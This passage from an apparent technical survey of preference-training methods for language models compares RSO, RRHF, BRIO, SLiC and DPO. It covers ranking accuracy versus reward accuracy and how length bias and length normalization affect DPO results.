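2. An 11-billion-parameter ranker compares each with one randomly chosen response from the SFT model. The reward is the log-odds that the ranker prefers the new response, so a response it favours with 88% probability scores about 2.
3. Rejection sampling keeps eight of the 64. After each pass it removes the accepted responses from the pool and recalculates r_max.
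4. The ranker labels four pairs made from the eight, and the model trains on them.

The parameter β controls how much the procedure relies on the ranker. When β is very large, the procedure keeps every response, which is ordinary SFT sampling. As β approaches zero, it keeps only the top-scoring responses, which is best-of-n selection. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to the ranker. They think best-of-n selection relies too much on the reward model. The eight best of 64 responses may also be hard to tell apart, which would make their labels noisy.

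In theory, RSO should use the same β for sampling as for the DPO loss. The experiments used 0.5 for sampling and 0.05 for the loss, so the pairs came from a distribution closer to the SFT model than the loss's optimum is. RSO is best understood as a practical way to get better responses that are still typical of that model.

### Did better sampling help?

In the earlier comparison of losses, DPO's loss had a higher win rate with RSO's pairs than with SFT samples, by nearly three points on Reddit summaries and just over one on dialogue. The ranker, the loss and the number of training responses stayed the same, so this comparison is fairly well controlled. Human raters also compared models trained with the same loss on the three kinds of pairs, choosing the best output and scoring every output from 1 to 5.

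| Source of pairs | Reddit, chosen as best | Reddit, quality | Dialogue, chosen as best | Dialogue, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of other models' outputs | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| SFT model | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| RSO | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

RSO won on both tasks. On Reddit, all three automatic judges ranked the SFT samples above the original human comparisons, but human raters ranked them below. Raters again preferred the original comparisons, by 21% to 11%, when the hinge on log-ratios replaced DPO's loss, so their preference was probably not due to chance. On dialogue, both the raters and the automatic judges preferred the SFT samples to the original pairs.

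Moving from the original pairs to SFT samples changes the source of the responses, but it also replaces the human labels with a ranker's, takes the prompts from a different dataset, and changes the number of pairs. On Reddit, losing the human labels may have outweighed the benefit of on-policy candidates. On dialogue, the model may have learned little from the original pairs. DPO reached a win rate of only 24.0% on them, and plain fine-tuning on the best of the model's own samples reached 25.0%.

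The difference between the tasks remained with a larger model of 11 billion parameters. On Reddit, the win rates were 85.0% for the original pairs, 85.7% for SFT samples and 86.0% for RSO. On dialogue, they were 52.8%, 66.8% and 70.3%. The source of the pairs can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on the data being replaced.

RSO's improvement over SFT samples could come from rejection sampling itself or just from having 64 responses to choose from. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on Reddit by varying the number of responses and whether the ranker compared random pairs once or ran a knockout tournament, as in SLiC-HF.

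| Responses used | Pairs | Win rate by the ranker | Win rate by PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT model | One round | 88.6% | 68.5% |
| 8 from the SFT model | Tournament | 90.7% | 68.6% |
| 64 from the SFT model | One round | 88.9% | 68.8% |
| 64 from the SFT model | Tournament | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 chosen by RSO | One round | 92.4% | 71.9% |
| 8 chosen by RSO | Tournament | 93.4% | 71.7% |

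(The first row is the setting that scored 69.0% in the comparison of losses. The paper gives both figures.)

A tournament among all 64 responses produced about three quarters of RSO's improvement, as judged by PaLM 2-L. Using more random pairs made almost no difference, nor did a tournament among eight responses. The benefit seems to come from comparisons between good responses, which a large tournament reaches in its later rounds and RSO selects from the start. RSO uses four training pairs per prompt, compared with 63 for the tournament.

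This also casts doubt on an earlier result. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao and colleagues concluded that more candidates don't help much, because increasing the number from 8 to 64 raised the win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%. But the ranker that labelled the pairs also measured that win rate. In RSO's tournaments, the same increase added 0.4 points when judged by the ranker and 2.5 points when judged by PaLM 2-L. SLiC-HF may have benefited from the extra candidates in a way that its ranker didn't measure.

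Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that the additional sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time, because many machines can generate responses for different prompts in parallel. A model can also write candidates for prompts that nobody has labelled. In one experiment, a model that had learned to summarize Reddit posts wrote summaries of news articles, and a ranker trained on Reddit comparisons ranked them. DPO on RSO's news pairs reached a win rate of 39.7%, compared with 37.4% for DPO on the original Reddit pairs.

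### Good responses or a clear difference

RRHF and RSO both suggest that a model needs good responses to learn from. The delta learning hypothesis holds that the difference between two responses can be enough, even if neither is as good as what the model already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues supported it by showing that models improved when trained on pairs that smaller models had written. A best-of-n learner should have become worse on such data, as Alpaca did when RRHF trained it on responses below its own level.

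RRHF's supervised term may account for much of the conflict. It trains the model to imitate the best response, even if that response is mediocre. Once the model orders a pair correctly, the ranking loss stops acting on that pair and only imitation remains. DPO without a supervised term uses only the difference between the responses. If this is right, the ceiling in RRHF's results comes from the supervised term and doesn't apply to preference training in general.

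Imitation alone can't explain how close RRHF's models came to that ceiling. In the experiment with ordinary beam search, the best responses averaged −1.00. Alpaca reached −1.14 by imitating them and −1.03 with the ranking loss added. Running RRHF on the dataset's responses without the supervised term would test the explanation by showing whether Alpaca still falls below −1.18, but Yuan and colleagues did not report such a run.

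SLiC-HF is also evidence that a supervised term doesn't always limit a model to the quality of the text it imitates. Its supervised term used the target texts, but the trained model's summaries beat those texts 86% of the time. This may be because its ranking loss kept acting on correctly ordered pairs until the gap between them reached a set margin.

A model can learn from the difference between two responses only if that difference is clear and relevant. Two samples from the same model may be too alike. In an experiment by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, training Llama 3 on pairs of refusals that were too similar made it refuse less often, even though the pairs were on-policy, as in DPO's recipe. Pairs from a larger and a smaller model differ more consistently in quality, but the responses may be far from anything the trained model would write. The *DCRM* measure is one attempt to balance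 these two concerns.

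## Whether likelihood still measures quality, and the part length plays

BRIO and SLiC aimed to train a model whose likelihoods rank its outputs by quality. One can then generate several outputs and keep the most probable, without a separate scorer. DPO instead compares log-ratios between the model's likelihoods and a reference model's, so a model can reach a low DPO loss and still assign the worse output a higher likelihood in many pairs.

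### How well calibration worked

BART gave the better of two candidate summaries the higher probability only 54.80% of the time. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test after training, BRIO did so 79.63% of the time. Choosing the more probable summary from every pair gives an average ROUGE-1 score of 44.88 with BART's probabilities and 50.10 with BRIO's. The highest possible average is 53.99.

Those pairs contain only the best and the worst candidate for each article, which are the easiest to tell apart. Liu and colleagues also ranked all 16 candidates by likelihood and by ROUGE-1, and measured the correlation between the two orders:

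| Candidates written by | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.0470 | 0.1839 |
| PEGASUS | 0.1205 | 0.2768 |

The second row is the fairer comparison because both models ranked the same summaries. In the first row each model ranked its own, and BRIO's may have differed less in quality. (For these figures, Liu and colleagues chose the length exponent that gave the highest correlation on validation data.)

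A correlation of 0.1839 is low. If likelihoods and ROUGE scores are roughly normally distributed, BRIO orders a random pair of its own candidates correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for BART. But no model could come close to a correlation of 1, because many of the 16 candidates are nearly equal and ROUGE depends on the wording of a target text that the model can't see.

Beam search is a more practical test. If likelihood tracks quality, a wider beam should give better outputs.

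| Beam width | BART, ROUGE-1 | BRIO, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

BART's score fell by 1.5 points between the narrowest beam and the widest, while BRIO's rose by 0.45. The gain is small for a beam 25 times as wide, but BRIO no longer showed the beam search curse (output getting worse as the beam widens) on this dataset.

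Zhao and colleagues saw the same change in SLiC. With beam search, the quality of the calibrated models kept rising up to 20 candidates, the most they tried, though more slowly beyond about 10. It also rose when they drew outputs by nucleus sampling and kept the most probable one. On CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a small calibrated model with many candidates could beat a larger one that used more computation.

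### Decoding without length normalization

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a calibrated model still needs length normalization during beam search. The last column gives the share of RedditTIFU summaries that repeat a word or phrase back to back, which happens in 0.09% of the target texts.

| Model | Length normalization | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | Average change | Repetition |
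|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | No | 39.37 | 50.28 | −5.15% | 0.26% |
| Fine-tuned only | Yes | 44.74 | 53.67 | – | 0.90% |
| SLiC | No | 46.44 | 54.42 | +3.31% | 0.03% |
| SLiC | Yes | 46.49 | 54.64 | +3.42% | 0.12% |

Without length normalization, the fine-tuned model lost more than five points on CNN/DailyMail, while the calibrated model lost almost nothing and produced less repetition. SLiC's ranking loss compares total log-likelihoods, as does beam search without normalization, so training had already corrected the probabilities that the search compares.

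(The SLiC paper gives two opposite accounts of the problem. Its introduction describes models that underestimate the likelihood of long outputs, and a later passage describes fine-tuned models that are biased towards long ones. The table fits the introduction, because dividing by length helps long outputs and would only make a bias towards them worse.)

### Likelihood as a judge of dialogue

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model's likelihoods could also predict human preferences. They scored responses by average log-probability per token and counted how often the chosen response in a human-labelled pair scored higher than the rejected one.

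| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaMA | 45.09% |
| Alpaca | 45.13% |
| Alpaca after PPO | 46.03% |
| Alpaca after RRHF | 61.75% |
| The reward model that supplied RRHF's rankings | 68.49% |

RRHF raised Alpaca's accuracy from below chance to almost two thirds of the way between chance and the reward model's accuracy. This is a good result for a model that learned from the reward model's rankings rather than from the labels the reward model was trained on.

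PPO and RRHF started from the same Alpaca model and reached the same average reward, −1.03. In a human comparison of their answers, RRHF won 27 times, PPO won 25 times and 48 were ties, so the two models wrote about equally well. RRHF's likelihoods were a fair guide to human preferences, but PPO's were worse than chance, so a model can evidently learn to write better answers without learning to rank them.

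### Two ways to count a correct ranking

DPO makes this separation part of the loss. It counts A and B as correctly ordered because A's implicit reward is 0.3 higher, although the trained model still gives B about 22,000 times A's probability.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) examined how often this happens. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy, the more common measure for DPO models, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. A and B count as correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy.

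They measured the ranking accuracy of well-known open models on common preference datasets, and most scored below 60%. On UltraFeedback, they required the correct order of all four responses to a prompt, which is much harder than ordering a pair. The table gives their results for AlpacaFarm, a set of human comparisons. The last column is the median accuracy they calculated for a perfectly trained model over a range of β values.

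| Model | Average per token | Total log-likelihood | Ideal, total log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 40% | 99% |

With total log-likelihoods, all four models do worse than chance. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers the total. Averaging over tokens removes most of this disadvantage and brings the models to just above 50%.

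These figures are far below BRIO's 79.63%, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. BRIO ranked summaries generated by BART, the model it started from, and the two summaries in each pair were about twenty ROUGE points apart. The chat models ranked responses written by other systems, and their rankings were compared with human labels, which are noisy even when the difference in quality is real.

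### Why DPO leaves the order unchanged

The ideal accuracy comes from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If a share a of people prefer the chosen response, a perfectly trained model satisfies

P*(chosen) / P*(rejected) = [ P_ref(chosen) / P_ref(rejected) ] · [ a / (1 − a) ]^(1/β)

The reference model assigns log-likelihoods of −26 to A and −13 to B. With β = 0.1, if 75% of people prefer A, the preference adds 11 nats to A's log-likelihood relative to B's, and B remains about 7.5 times as probable as A. If 80% prefer A, the preference adds almost 14 nats, and A becomes 2.4 times as probable as B. Even perfect training therefore makes A more probable than B only if about 79% of people or more prefer A.

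Chen and colleagues call the difference between actual and ideal accuracy the "alignment gap", and it ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The upper figure probably exaggerates the problem. When all the raters of a pair agreed, a is 1 and the formula gives an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues replaced a with a number slightly below 1. The ideal model then ranks nearly every such pair correctly, even if a larger group of raters would have disagreed.

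The gap also reflects how far the loss has to fall. Let c be the log-likelihood by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability only once the DPO loss on the pair is below

−log σ(βc)

For A and B, c is 13 and the threshold is 0.241. Training has lowered the loss on this pair from 0.693 to 0.554 without changing its order. If c were 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007 to change the order. Gaps that large are more likely between long responses, and Chen and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

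They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 training pairs. When Pythia's validation loss was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had originally misordered. Training had mostly widened the gap between the two responses in pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

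A smaller β weakens this effect, as the experiments of Liu, Liu and Cohan showed, because it loosens the tie to the reference model.

### A failure or a different goal?

Chen and colleagues describe low ranking accuracy as a fundamental flaw of RLHF and DPO, but they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They consider it more relevant in practice than reward accuracy because users receive text sampled from the trained model, not from the log-ratio used to compute reward accuracy.

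That argument is only partly convincing. If B is 22,000 times as probable as A, the model will write B 22,000 times as often, but a user rarely cares about two exact texts. Suppose a chat model has one short refusal with a probability of 0.01 and a million different helpful answers that share the remaining 0.99 equally. The refusal is then about 10,000 times as probable as any one helpful answer. The model would fail every pairwise test between the refusal and a helpful answer, yet it would still help 99% of the time. A beam search that found the most probable text would return the refusal.

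Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rates based on GPT-4's judgments of 500 responses. The two rose together early in DPO training, but as the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They repeated the comparison with a version of DPO that multiplies the reference model's part of the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, and the two measures agreed better when the factor was large. They suspect that pushing the responses in a pair too far apart damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

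For a chat model that samples its answers, low ranking accuracy is therefore better understood as the result of a different goal rather than as a failure. Ranking accuracy does matter in other uses, since translation systems still search for probable outputs and multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities of the options. Chen and colleagues also worry about models that judge their own outputs, since a poor ranking could feed back into later training. However, a model that judges by writing out a verdict doesn't use these likelihoods, and a DPO model can also score outputs with its implicit reward, though computing it requires keeping the reference model.

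### How the scores count length

Length strongly affects all these comparisons. BRIO, RRHF, SimPO and RePO correct for it by normalizing log-likelihoods by length, while SLiC, SLiC-HF and DPO use unnormalized sums over tokens.

A hinge loss on total log-likelihoods, unadjusted for length, can favour long responses even if the data do not. If response A is twice as long as B and its total is 10 lower, SLiC-HF's loss with a margin of 1 is 11 when people prefer A, but zero when they prefer B, because B's lead already exceeds the margin. The model learns more from the pairs in which the longer response wins because its likelihoods start out favouring the shorter one.

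DPO has no such imbalance at the start of training, because all log-ratios begin at zero. But the score is still a sum over tokens, so each of A's twenty tokens receives as strong a push as each of B's ten, and a long response can build up a large log-ratio from many small changes.

Researchers disagree on whether the average per token is the right alternative. Meng and colleagues chose it for SimPO because they thought decoding roughly follows it. Chen and colleagues object that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood, so a ranking based on it may have no practical meaning. Each group is right about a different decoder, since beam search can compare averages, whereas sampling compares neither averages nor totals.

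### Longer answers under DPO

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. Chosen responses were on average 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data (79.6 tokens versus 75.7) and 8% longer in the Reddit data (37.9 versus 35.2). But the trained models gave answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β gave longer answers.

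*Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced the Tulu 2 models, had already reported that larger models generally gave longer answers after DPO. Summaries also kept getting longer when Zhao and colleagues trained a model with SLiC-HF directly on OpenAI's pairs, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's loss.

Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. They conclude that the model exploits errors in its implicit reward on unfamiliar text, much as PPO exploits errors in a separate reward model.

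Some of that correlation would appear in any model that differs from its reference model. When the trained model samples a token, the expected log-ratio for that token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The summed log-ratio therefore tends to grow as the model's own answers get longer, whatever the model has learned about length. This doesn't explain why the answers doubled in length, and Park and colleagues may well be right about the cause, but the correlation is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems.

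Their remedy is to subtract α times the length from the reward in the RLHF objective, where α is the penalty per token, and then to repeat DPO's derivation. The difference inside the logistic function becomes

β [ h(chosen) − h(rejected) ] + α ( |chosen| − |rejected| )

The last term penalizes length, though its sign may look wrong for a penalty. A longer chosen response increases the difference, which makes the pair look better ordered than it is and reduces its weight, so the model learns less from it. A shorter chosen response has the opposite effect. In the ideal solution, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by e^(−α/β), so with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1 an answer loses about 10% of its probability per token.

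The penalty kept answers close to the SFT model's length. At a given β, its effect on the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was small and not statistically significant. The benefit was clearer between models whose answers were equally long. Models with the penalty and a small β matched the answer length of ordinary DPO with β = 0.5, and their win rates were almost 20% higher on dialogue and almost 15% higher on summaries. Raising β also shortens answers, but it limits every other change made by training.

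The penalty also changed the course of training. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch and had reached its best win rate by then. With the penalty, the model kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO learns length first because it is easy to learn, and that longer answers win more often because GPT-4 is biased toward them. This would explain why many people had found that DPO stops improving after a few hundred steps.

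*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood, to separate a preference for verbosity from the other information in a pair. Models trained this way gave answers 10% to 40% shorter than those from existing methods and performed better, especially in reasoning.

### Length normalization in an open recipe

The Allen Institute for AI chose the simplest remedy for its open models. In *Tulu 3* (2024), its researchers divided each log-ratio in DPO by the length of the response:

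−log σ( β [ h(chosen) / |chosen| − h(rejected) / |rejected| ] )

This is the score RRHF and SimPO use, with the reference model added back. It loses DPO's exact link to the RLHF objective, because that link depends on total log-ratios. It also changes the scale of β. The reported β = 5 is equivalent to the familiar 0.1 per unit of total log-ratio for a 50-token response, and to 0.01 for a 500-token response.

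A's log-ratio of 2 becomes 0.1 per token, and B's log-ratio of −1 becomes −0.1. The table shows the pair's weight under each version of the loss, depending on which response people chose.

| Loss | A's lead | Weight if A is chosen | Weight if B is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DPO with length penalty, β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalized DPO, β = 5 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

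Normalization also divides the gradient on each token's log-probability by the length of the response, so the gradient is half as large for each of A's 20 tokens as for each of B's 10.

The researchers compared several methods on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model. The scores are averages over their benchmarks, which include tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety.

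| Method | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, better of two runs | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO, better of two runs | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT model, and the researchers adopted it for their final 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of normalization, though. They ran the normalized loss with six settings and ordinary DPO with one. With the same learning rate and three epochs, the best normalized run beat DPO by only half a point, and the other three scored the same or lower. Cutting training from three epochs to one raised the normalized loss's score by 3.9 points at β = 5, but they didn't try one epoch with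 ordinary DPO.

(*Tulu 3* credits the normalized loss to the original DPO paper in one place and to the SimPO paper in another. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived uses totals.)

The researchers expected normalization to reduce the length bias in preference data, but this comparison doesn't include response lengths, so it can't confirm that. Park and colleagues' comparison at equal length is better evidence that correcting for length helps. However, it tested a length penalty rather than division by length, and on only one 2.8-billion-parameter model.
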